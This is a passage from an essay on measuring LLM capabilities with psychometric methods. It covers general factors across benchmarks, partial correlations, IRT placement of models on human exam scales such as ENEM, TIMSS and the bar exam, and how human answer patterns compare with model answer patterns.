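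The results do not quite support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted the S-shaped version without size, and its main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because of the curve rather than the addition of size. The new model also did not clearly predict better than an existing method. Kearns hid one task at a time and used the capabilities estimated from the other 18 to predict how the best fifth of models scored on the hidden task. The new model's average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the existing method and 3.56 for size alone, but the difference between the new model and the existing method could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64).

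Larger models may score higher because they are more capable, in which case adjusting for size also removes some of that ability. The same applies to release date, which Zhu used because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for it lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error on the drop includes zero.

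### Looking for separate skills

If models have separate skills in different subjects, their results on questions from the same subject should correlate more strongly with each other than with results from other subjects. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson looked for this pattern in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. Their 2026 Stanford project, *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, used 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions.

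Their headline figure is 0.998 for a coefficient called hierarchical omega, which they read as 99.8% of the items' common variance coming from one general factor. They calculated it as

(Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)),

where the sums run over all the items. The loadings came from a version of IRT that has only one ability, so the calculation could not have found a second. With 428 items, the formula also gives a value near 1 almost regardless of the data. If every loading were only 0.3, the result would still be 0.98.

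Other results from the project are more informative. After removing the general factor, Sharma and colleagues found that two items from the same subject were no more alike than two from different subjects. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the main differences in how models responded to items. But average accuracy was 17%, and with so many wrong answers from so few models, modest differences between subjects would be hard to detect. The analysis doesn't support reporting separate subject scores, but it is only weak evidence against the existence of separate skills.

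In a much larger analysis, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did find separate components. They used more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the leaderboard that Kearns studied. They compared six possible structures and preferred a bifactor model, in which each item depends on a general factor and on a second factor for its own benchmark. When tested on pairs of one right and one wrong answer that the analysis had not used, the bifactor model gave the right answer a higher probability of being correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone.

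The general factor rose strongly with model size, but most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly did. Models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor for IFEval, a test of following instructions, and lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of informal reasoning. This would not happen if all six benchmarks measured only one thing. But the benchmarks' names only partly describe the structure that remains after the general factor. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, flexible statistical models still fitted the data well.

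They also found that differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in benchmark scores. The person or organisation that submitted the model accounted for about 9%, more than the model's architecture (4%) or type of tuning (2%). This is another reason to compare models from many developers.

### Adding a test of a different skill

The invented team can check whether the agreement is specific to the competence by giving its 12 models a third test, of a skill that the admissions exam is not meant to measure, such as vocabulary. This control test should have the same format as the other two and spread the models' scores about as widely. If most models scored close to full marks on it, it would correlate weakly with everything, and the benchmark would look specific even if it was not.

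Suppose the benchmark correlates at 0.76 with the exam and at 0.70 with the vocabulary test, and the exam and the vocabulary test correlate at 0.72 (all invented). The partial correlation is what remains between the benchmark and the exam after removing what vocabulary scores predict in each. With *b*, *e* and *v* for the three tests,

*r*(*be*, given *v*) = (*r*(*be*) − *r*(*bv*) × *r*(*ev*)) / √((1 − *r*(*bv*)²)(1 − *r*(*ev*)²))

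= (0.76 − 0.70 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.72²)) = 0.256 / 0.496 = 0.52.

Fisher's transformation gives an interval for this figure too, but each control variable reduces the effective number of models by one, so the standard error is 1/√(12 − 4), or 0.35. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.85, which includes zero, so the team cannot conclude from 12 models that the benchmark and the exam share anything beyond what vocabulary also captures. The team would need at least 16 independent models for an interval around 0.52 to exclude zero, and about 28 for an 80% chance of detecting a true value of that size.

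The second difficulty is measurement error in the control test, which adding more models would not remove. Controlling for a noisy test removes too little of the general factor. A single factor with loadings of about 0.86 for the benchmark, 0.88 for the exam and 0.81 for vocabulary would produce these three correlations. In that case all three tests would measure only one shared ability, and the remaining correlation of 0.52 would arise entirely because the vocabulary test measures that ability imperfectly.

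Reliability estimates help distinguish these cases. Suppose, as before, that the benchmark's reliability is 0.80 and the exam's is 0.90. Correcting all three correlations for measurement error gives a partial correlation of 0.60 if the vocabulary test's reliability is also 0.80, but about zero if it is 0.66. The team therefore needs a long control test whose reliability it has measured. A public benchmark with several hundred questions would serve better than 40 new questions, and an average over control tests in several subjects would be better still, because it comes closer to the general factor than any one subject does.

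This test need not take much work. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) released the answers and scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They suggest that anyone with a new benchmark run it on some of the same models and compare the results with the released scores.

The exam itself provides a fair standard for judging the benchmark's partial correlation. As with simple correlations, the team can correlate 40 of the real questions with the other 60, this time controlling for vocabulary. If the partial correlation is 0.55 for the real questions and 0.52 for the imitation, the imitation is about as specific as the exam. A broad admissions exam may measure little in these models beyond the general factor, so the team shouldn't expect an imitation to measure more.

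### Separating the skill from the format

Two tests can also agree because they use the same answer format. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by each of several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented example for two skills and two formats, with each test's reliability on the diagonal.

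| | Quantitative, multiple choice | Vocabulary, multiple choice | Quantitative, short answer | Vocabulary, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative, multiple choice | 0.80 | | | |
| Vocabulary, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.82 | | |
| Quantitative, short answer | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.78 | |
| Vocabulary, short answer | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, restates Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. The reliabilities should be the highest values. Correlations between tests of the same skill in different formats (0.66 and 0.64 here) are the convergent evidence and should be substantial. They should also be higher than the correlations between different skills, whether the formats differ (0.52 and 0.50) or match (0.70 and 0.68).

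The invented results fail the last comparison because tests that share a format agree slightly more than tests that share a skill. The team's benchmark and the admissions exam share both, so part of their 0.76 agreement could come from skill at multiple-choice questions. Experiments on answer format can measure that part more directly.

Convergent evidence is usually easier to obtain than discriminant evidence. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) tested for both in 360 checks on personality traits in simulated users. The correlation between two methods of measuring the same trait was significantly above zero in 99% of the checks, but it exceeded the correlations between different traits measured by the same method in only 71%.

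Existing benchmarks do not neatly pair skills with formats, so Desai and colleagues adapted the idea by labelling each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure and comparing correlations within and between labels. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated with each other about as strongly as with benchmarks of their own kind.

They confirmed this with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one IRT model with a single ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then compared how well the two predicted hidden answers. Separate abilities helped slightly less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark (a gain of 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016). The method can detect a difference where one exists, since the gain was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests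 were paired with tests of refusing too much.

In a regression on the correlations between pairs of benchmarks, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Much of the format effect came from benchmarks with free answers graded by another language model. Multiple-choice benchmarks and free-answer benchmarks scored by exact match were less clearly separated from each other, so the effect may be smaller for exams with fixed answer keys.

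The same comparison can reveal a mislabelled benchmark. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but models' accuracy on it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Its questions describe ambiguous situations, and the right answer is often that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can miss this through poor reasoning as well as bias.

### Medical benchmarks and clinical performance

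*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) compares models' scores on medical and general benchmarks with their performance on clinical tasks, which are closer to the work a medical exam is meant to predict. It draws on 702 evaluations of 85 models on such tasks, gathered from 168 published studies. MedQA scores had the highest correlation with performance on the clinical tasks, at 0.59.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with clinical performance |
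|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing questions | 0.588 |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | Clinical knowledge | 0.542 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.540 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.524 |
| PubMedQA | Medical research abstracts | 0.390 |
| MMLU Anatomy | Anatomy | 0.297 |

Benchmarks agreed with each other much better than with clinical results. MedQA's average correlation was 0.81 with other medical benchmarks and 0.87 with general ones, but 0.59 with clinical results. Kim and Yoon take this drop as a sign that the benchmarks miss much of clinical competence. Noise probably lowered the clinical correlation too, because the studies tested an average of only 3.6 models on each clinical task and used different tasks, graders and scales.

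Comparing benchmarks against the same noisy outcome is safer. MedQA's correlation with clinical performance is then only 0.05 higher than that of GSM8K (school mathematics) and 0.06 higher than that of programming. If MedQA and GSM8K correlate at about 0.8 (a guess, since the study reports only averages), the partial correlation of MedQA with clinical performance, controlling for GSM8K, is about 0.3. The medical questions seem to add something, but much of their predictive power is not specific to medicine.

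Even this may overstate how well MedQA tracks clinical performance. Two thirds of the clinical evaluations used multiple-choice questions, and 16% of them drew on specialists' board exams. MedQA scores tracked performance on board-exam questions well, but were less accurate for case descriptions and patients' common questions. They also tracked diagnosis better than communication with patients. Kim and Yoon had to estimate about 40% of the benchmark scores from the others because nobody had published them. The results fit the small experiment by Alaa and colleagues, in which rank on MedQA had almost no relation to rank on real hospital cases.

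### A network of tested relations

Each of these checks compares a few correlations with what we would expect from the construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that claims about a capability need a whole network of such expectations, set out before anyone builds the benchmark. The idea comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who described a nomological network as a set of stated relations among constructs and between constructs and observable results. A construct gets its meaning from its place in that network.

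Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human abilities, reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. The network might predict that reasoning correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The theory also has a general factor at the top, so it predicts some correlation among all the broad abilities. Researchers would first build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, then combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then measure how this score correlates with other abilities across many models and compare those correlations with the predicted ones.

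Denny Borsboom, a psychologist, defends a stricter account, in which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for LLMs, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. Research on models' internal workings has so far mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition.

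Messick and his successor Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies how people interpret and use the score, which avoids the question of whether the construct exists. Freiesleben objects that they say little about what the construct is, and that they mix measurement with the consequences of using a test. But he accepts that the accounts can complement each other, and Kane held that theoretical constructs usually need a network. The conflict seems small for an imitation benchmark. In Messick's terms, the team has an interpretation of the score to defend, and testing a set of predicted correlations is one way to defend it.

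Borsboom raises a more serious objection to networks, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it will show up in correlations, so agreement with the network is at least necessary. That is right, but the general factor makes many such checks too easy to pass. When nearly all benchmarks correlate positively, a prediction that reasoning correlates with working memory will hold for almost any pair of tests. A prediction of no correlation, such as between reasoning and emotional intelligence, will probably fail even if both tests are good.

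Predictions about which correlation will be larger are more useful for LLMs. The invented team could predict that its benchmark will agree more closely with the admissions exam than with the vocabulary test, and more closely with a physics test than with a history test. It should write these predictions down before running the models. When results contradict a network, a researcher can blame either the test or the theory, and Freiesleben admits there is no simple way to decide which to blame. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature.

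### If the general ability is real

A defender of the benchmark can reply that a real general ability would produce the same high correlations. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, yet mathematics exams are still accepted as measures of mathematics. If quantitative reasoning depends heavily on general ability, a good test of it will correlate with nearly every other mental test.

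The reply is correct that a correlation of 0.70 with a vocabulary test does not show that the benchmark has failed. But by the same reasoning, the 0.76 correlation is not evidence that the benchmark measures the specific competence, since a test of general ability alone could agree with the exam just as well. The reply also does not settle whether the general factor is a broad competence or partly reflects practice with exam questions, which newer and larger models have had more of. The medical results are some evidence against practice as the whole explanation, because programming and mathematics scores also predicted clinical results, although many of those clinical results came from multiple-choice questions.

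Benchmarks can also measure something beyond a dominant factor. Zhu tested whether four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work formed a factor of their own, and they did not by the rule fixed in advance. Zhu then hid each one and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and a version with three factors explained 81%. This small gain reversed with a different family of prediction methods. Zhu recommends that builders of new benchmarks run both kinds of test, since a skill can add useful information without being distinct enough to form a separate factor.

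The source of the agreement may not matter for the ranking claim. A benchmark that measures only general ability will rank models nearly correctly as long as they differ mainly in general ability. It will misrank models with an unusual mix of abilities, such as those with extra training in mathematics.

The team could take a few open models that exist in both a general version and a version tuned for mathematics, and give all of them the benchmark, the exam and the vocabulary test. This would be a stronger check than testing another dozen ordinary models. If the tuned versions score higher than the general ones on the benchmark and the exam but not on vocabulary, a general factor cannot explain the pattern. If they score higher only on the exam, the benchmark does not measure the skill, however well it ranked the original 12 models.

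## Placing models on the exam's human scale

A benchmark only compares models with one another, even if it agrees with its source exam for the right reasons. Many reports also place a model among human candidates, for instance "in the top 10%". A percentile is the percentage of a group that scores below a given result. To calculate a model's percentile, testers need its answers to the exam's own items, marked by the exam's rules, and the results of a defined group of people.

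### Why the exam's conversion table does not fit the imitation

Suppose candidates on the invented admissions exam average 60 right answers out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15 and a roughly normal distribution. The exam's table then puts 70 right answers at the 75th percentile. The team's model got 28 of 40 imitation items right, which is also 70%, so the team might report that the model scored at the 75th percentile.

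In the invented pilot, however, people got 71% of the imitation items right and only 62% of the real ones. If the imitation is nine points easier, 70% on it corresponds to about 61% on the exam, which is the 53rd percentile. Real exam papers also vary in difficulty from year to year, so exam boards usually work out a new table for each one. The team would need to make one for the imitation too.

The team could avoid the problem by giving the model the exam itself, which would place the model directly on the human scale. But the model may have seen the exam's questions in training. Writing new questions removes most of that risk, but the team then has to link the benchmark's scale to the exam's.

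### Linking through shared test takers or shared items

The most direct link comes from people who take both tests. If their scores on the imitation have an average of *x̄* and a standard deviation of *s*ₓ, and their exam scores have an average of *ȳ* and a standard deviation of *s*ᵧ, linear linking converts an imitation score *x* into

*y* = *ȳ* + (*s*ᵧ / *s*ₓ)(*x* − *x̄*).

In an invented example, 200 people average 71% on the imitation, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and 62% on the exam, with a standard deviation of 15. A score of 70% on the imitation converts to 62 + (15/12) × (70 − 71), or about 61% on the exam. A score of 90% converts to about 86%. The conversion lowers the first score by about nine points but the second by only about four, so subtracting nine points from every score would place strong models too low.

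The conversion does not reduce the uncertainty in the model's own score. The Wilson interval for a score of 28 out of 40 is 55% to 82%, which converts to an exam score between about 42% and 76%. Even if the link is perfect, the model is somewhere between the 11th and 85th percentiles.

If nobody can sit both tests, shared questions can link them instead. The team mixes 20 real exam questions with its imitations and gives the set to volunteers. If the volunteers get 75% of those 20 right and the exam's candidates got 65% (invented figures), the volunteers are the stronger group, and ordinary candidates would find the imitation harder than the volunteers did. This works only if the shared questions are typical of the exam and the volunteers have not already seen them.

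The 12 models have also taken both tests, so the team could use them as the shared test takers. But the resulting score conversion may not hold for people. If models scored two points higher on the imitation than on the exam, and people scored nine points higher, a conversion based on models would put the same model at a different percentile than one based on people.

### From item values to an ability estimate

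Item response theory handles shared items more systematically, by giving each item its own values on the exam's scale. As a reminder, ENEM's three-parameter formula for a taker of ability θ is

*P*(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

An invented item has discrimination *a* = 1.5, difficulty *b* = 1 and guessing value *c* = 0.2. An average candidate, with θ = 0, has a 0.2 + 0.8/(1 + exp(1.5)), or 35%, chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 60% at θ = 1 and 85% at θ = 2. Some testing programmes multiply *a* by 1.7 in the formula, which would raise the chance at θ = 2 to 94% for the same *a*, so anyone who reuses published item values has to check which version of the formula they belong to.

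To place a model, testers keep the item values from human candidates fixed and look for the ability that best fits the model's answers. For each possible ability they multiply together *P* for every item the model got right and 1 − *P* for every item it got wrong. The product, *L*(θ), is the likelihood of that exact set of answers. One common estimate is then an average of the possible abilities, weighted by their likelihood and by how common each ability is among candidates, *w*:

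estimate = Σ θ *L*(θ) *w*(θ) / Σ *L*(θ) *w*(θ).

Suppose two models answer only the item above and an easier one with *b* = −1 that is otherwise the same. Each model gets one of the two right. The table gives the likelihood of their answers at five levels of ability.

| Ability | Weight | Easy right, hard wrong | Easy wrong, hard right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
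| 0 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The weighted averages are −0.07 for the first model and −0.56 for the second. The second model gets the lower estimate even though it solved the hard item, because someone who misses the easy item most likely guessed the hard one. That inference is sensible for people but may be unfair to a language model, which can fail an easy question for reasons unrelated to its ability to solve hard ones.

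The hypothetical team has no item parameters for its 40 imitations. It could hold the real questions' parameters fixed, estimate each volunteer's ability, and then estimate each imitation's difficulty on the same scale. A hundred answers per item might be enough for a rough estimate of difficulty (*b*), but estimating discrimination (*a*) and guessing (*c*) as well usually requires many hundreds of answers.

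### Ten models on Brazil's ENEM scale

Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, used the official item values for ENEM. They ran ten language models in 54 configurations on 358 questions from the 2022 and 2023 exams, which gave 19,332 answers. The questions cover mathematics, natural sciences, human sciences and languages. They also fitted a second version of the item response model to candidates' answers, with a separate ability for each of the four domains.

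DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o had almost the same overall accuracy. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers, then the estimated ability in standard deviations from the average candidate.

| Domain | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75.4%, 1.27 | 74.9%, 1.73 |
| Mathematics | 68.2%, 1.69 | 29.5%, −0.42 |
| Natural sciences | 66.7%, 1.70 | 80.0%, 1.79 |
| Human sciences | 82.2%, 1.20 | 95.6%, 2.04 |
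| Languages | 84.4%, 1.22 | 93.3%, 1.83 |

In mathematics, the two models are more than two standard deviations apart. GPT-4o is below the average candidate in mathematics but about two standard deviations above average in human sciences. The percentages for each domain already show these differences, although Taschetto and Fileto present finding them as an advantage of IRT over accuracy. IRT adds more in natural sciences, where GPT-4o's accuracy is 13 percentage points higher but the two models' estimated abilities are nearly equal. IRT also places the models on the same scale as 665,421 human candidates, who averaged 39.8% across all domains. The strongest models, such as o3, were in the top 1%.

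Like GPT-4o, people have uneven profiles. Candidates' abilities in natural sciences and mathematics correlated at only 0.42. If abilities are normally distributed, about one in ten candidates as good as GPT-4o at science would be no better than it was at mathematics.

The exact values are doubtful for several reasons. Each model's published scores match a single year's paper of about 180 questions, or about 45 per domain, and the estimates have no error bars. Llama 4 Scout got 27% of the mathematics questions right, slightly fewer than GPT-4o, but its estimated ability in mathematics is 0.80 against GPT-4o's −0.42. IRT can reorder models with similar scores, but a difference this large, from so few right answers, looks more like an error than a real difference in ability. ENEM also scores its four domains separately, so the single ability estimate for all questions combines item values from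 four scales. INEP, the agency that runs the exam, does not fully disclose how it links each year's paper to its 2009 baseline, so outsiders can only approximate the official scores.

The exam also has a ceiling, which o3 reached in human sciences by answering all 45 questions correctly. Its ability estimate of 2.79 depends heavily on the weights in the formula, which treat very high abilities as rare because few candidates have them. Without those weights, a perfect score would give an infinite estimate. Models released since then are stronger, so ENEM probably can't place them any more precisely than "near the top".

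### Comparing models with eighth-graders in 56 regions

IRT changed the conclusion in a study that used a different exam. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025) used the eighth-grade mathematics questions from TIMSS 2011, an international study of school achievement. TIMSS tested random samples of about 4,000 students in each of 56 countries and regions, and released 88 of its questions with their item values. Of these, 48 are multiple-choice. The other 40 need a written answer, and ten of those can earn partial credit.

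Fang and colleagues gave the questions to four models that can read images: GPT-4V, Gemini-Pro-Vision and two versions of Qwen-VL. They used 11 slightly different sets of instructions, marked the answers by the official rules, and combined each model's 11 ability estimates. GPT-4V came first both by percentage of right answers and on the IRT scale. By percentage, its lead over South Korea, the best human group, was statistically significant (*p* < 0.01), which would suggest superhuman performance. On the IRT scale the lead was not significant (*p* = 0.24), and GPT-4V shared first place with South Korea, Singapore and Chinese Taipei. Some human groups also changed rank between the two methods; Hungary, for example, fell from 11th place by percentage to 16th on the IRT scale.

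IRT leaves the claim of superhuman performance unproven. The study's conclusion that IRT rejects the claim is too strong, because GPT-4V still had the highest estimate. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because the comparison is with each region's average student. A model that beat South Korea's average could still score below a large share of South Korean 13- and 14-year-olds.

The models' error bars are probably too narrow, because all 11 estimates come from the same 88 questions. Allowing for this would make the lead over South Korea even less certain. Contamination could also inflate the models' scores. The researchers thought it unlikely, partly because the models did not recognise the questions' ID numbers, but a model could easily learn a question without its ID.

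Few exams allow this kind of comparison. According to Fang and colleagues, an existing test can be reused only if it has a clear reference population, its items are public, and either the human answers or the item values are available. Many test makers keep their items private for commercial reasons or so that they can reuse them. Fang and colleagues knew of only two academic tests that were ready to use without a partnership, TIMSS and its sister reading study, PIRLS, though ENEM seems to qualify too.

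### How the reference group changes the claim

The best-known percentile claim for a language model is OpenAI's March 2023 announcement that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Multiple-choice questions and essays each count for half the marks. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400.

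The body that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report cited no source for the percentile it gave GPT-4. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure matches a chart from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July. The median score on the Uniform Bar Exam's scale was about 264 in February, compared with about 282 in July. Martínez then calculated GPT-4's percentile in several other groups.

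| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

GPT-4's score of 298 is in the top tenth of one group and the lower half of another. The last row can be calculated from the one above it. About 62% of first-time candidates scored below GPT-4, including the 31% or so who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. That leaves about 31% of first-time candidates who passed but scored below GPT-4, or about 45% of the 69% who passed.

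Martínez estimated the last two rows because no official distribution exists for first-time candidates. The estimate starts from their known average on the multiple-choice part. Martínez assumed the same average on the essays and a normal distribution, and derived the spread from New York's pass rate. The difference between the February and July rows does not depend on these assumptions. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test rejected the conclusion. The four rows could all be right, since each describes a different group. The term "test takers" was too vague to identify any of these groups, and readers who took GPT-4 to be better than nine out of ten lawyers were picturing a group close to the one in the last row.

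The scoring rules were also in doubt. Official graders use a detailed guide for each essay, train for the task and mark blind. The testers had legal training, but they compared GPT-4's essays with published good answers from Maryland, and the marks those answers received are unknown. The two-digit figures in the essay column are therefore less certain than they look.

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result, with 75.6% right against the original 75.7%, but the score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with detailed instructions and worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Percentiles magnify small differences near the middle of a distribution, where many candidates have similar scores, so a model's percentile should be reported with the prompt that produced it.

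### Pass marks and small human baselines

Comparing a model with a pass mark seems to avoid the choice of a reference group. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, tested ten models on four professional certificates in privacy and AI governance. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.1% and GPT-5 91.3%. They conclude that the best models "match or exceed human-level performance".

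The exam board reports weighted scores out of 500, with 300 as a pass, and keeps the weighting secret, so Witherspoon and colleagues had to guess the percentage needed to pass. They say in one place that 85% is generally enough and in another that the pass mark is roughly 66% to 83%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored above the whole range, so the uncertainty hardly affects them. Llama 3 70B's score of 81.1% on the US privacy law exam could be a pass or a fail.

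The questions also came from official sample exams, which the exam board wrote to imitate the real ones. The study includes no evidence that the samples are as hard as the real exams, and no results from people. A pass mark is a standard set by a board, and a model that clears it could be better than nearly all candidates or worse than most of them, depending on how many candidates pass.

Other benchmarks have been tested on people, but on very few people. SimpleBench consists of trick questions and puzzles about everyday situations, meant to be easy for people and hard for models. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 questions with six options each and gives a provisional human baseline of 83.7%, from nine people who answered some of the questions. The project's own page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, also gives this baseline and describes the sample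 as small.

Models have now reached that baseline. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the SimpleBench leaderboard with 76.4%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place with 81.9%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reports a leaderboard snapshot from 8 September with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, but Tabbit, a browser company, could not recheck the figures.

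It is unclear whether models have passed the human baseline, or when. Tabbit reports that each person answered 25 random questions. If the nine scores had a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure, but a plausible one for 25 questions), the standard error of their average would be 10/√9, or 3.3 points. With only nine people, a 95% interval extends 2.3 standard errors each way, from about 76% to 91%, which includes both Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% and Fable 5.1's 86.6%. The nine were also native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, not a random sample of any population. Their average can therefore be used to show that a model is about as good as these nine people, but not to assign it a percentile.

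### What the human scale assumes

Even with official items, correct marking and a large, well-defined group, an ability estimate assumes that the item values, which describe how human candidates respond, also hold for models. An item might have a difficulty of 2 because it depends on the date of an obscure treaty, which few 18-year-olds know. A candidate who gets it right has probably studied a lot of history. A model may have seen the date many times in training, so that the item's difficulty for models is closer to −2. The formula would still count the model's right answer as a sign of exceptional ability.

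Fang and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether tests validated only on people are valid for models. They argue that such tests are still better than benchmarks validated on nobody, and that the field will eventually need tests tried out on both. Their argument is reasonable for the level claim, which only compares scores. Whether a model got as many questions right as a first-time candidate at the 62nd percentile doesn't depend on what produced the answers. The ability claim, that the model has that candidate's ability, requires the item values to hold for models too.

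The standard error of a model's ability estimate doesn't show whether the item values hold for that model, because its formula assumes they are correct. Problems are more likely to show up in the individual answers, for instance when a model misses many questions that candidates of the same estimated ability nearly always get right.

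## Comparing which questions models and people get wrong

Two test takers can get the same total score with quite different abilities. The questions in this invented ten-item test are ordered from easiest to hardest for a group of candidates who average about 6. A person and a model each score 6 (1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one).

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
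|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates correct | 95% | 90% | 85% | 75% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The person gets the easy items right and starts missing them around the middle. The model misses three of the four easiest items but solves the four hardest. A university that takes a score of 6 to mean "can do the basics" would therefore misjudge the model, though not the person.

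Person-fit statistics detect answer patterns like the model's, which in people may come from cheating, carelessness or a misread instruction. One simple statistic counts the pairs of items in which the test taker misses the easier item and solves the harder one. Six right and four wrong answers give 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The easier item is the wrong one in 1 of the person's pairs and 21 of the model's, while random answers would give about 12.

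A more precise statistic uses the likelihood *L* from item response theory, the product of the chances of each of the taker's answers. The person's pattern has a likelihood of about 1 in 39, and the model's about 1 in 280,000. Since *L* shrinks as a test gets longer, testers compare its logarithm with the average and standard deviation (SD) expected for takers of the same ability:

fit = (ln *L* − expected ln *L*) / SD.

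The person's fit statistic is 1.1 and the model's is −5.0. Testers usually look more closely at values below about −2. The statistic does not show why a pattern of answers is odd, so someone still has to read the items the model missed.

### Whether the same questions are hard

Another check correlates how often people answer each item correctly with how often models do, across the whole test. A high correlation means that the items people get wrong most often tend to be the ones models get wrong most often, even if models do better on every item.

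*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compares models with students on 1,053 multiple-choice items, using published student results. A national survey of US schools supplied 549 items on reading, history and economics. The other 504 were Cambridge reading items for learners of English. The researchers tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each option letter and averaged it over four orderings of the options. A model matched the students on an item if, for example, it gave the correct option a probability of 60% and 60% of students chose that option.

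Large models put nearly all their probability on one option, so the researchers first flattened the probabilities to fit the students' answers as closely as possible. They fitted and tested on the same data, so the results are a best case. The closest match was on the Cambridge items for intermediate learners, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models. Correlations for the school subjects were mostly weaker and varied a lot between grades. On some fourth-grade history items, models were more confident when the question was harder for students. Larger models did not clearly match students better, and the models resembled one another far more than they resembled students.

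An older study, *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024), found much closer agreement for some models. It put 20 college algebra questions to six models, 150 times each, and compared each question's estimated difficulty for the models with its difficulty for US undergraduates, at least 99 per question. The correlation was 0.83 for GPT-3.5, 0.72 for GPT-4, 0.18 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Llama 2. The 0.83 was the highest of six results, and with 20 questions its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 0.93.

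Ranking questions in a similar order of difficulty to students did not make a model's difficulty values accurate. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) points out that GPT-3.5's values had a typical error of 1.90, on items whose difficulties span only −2 to 2. Llama 2 had the smallest error of the six models, 1.37, although its order of difficulty was unrelated to the students'.

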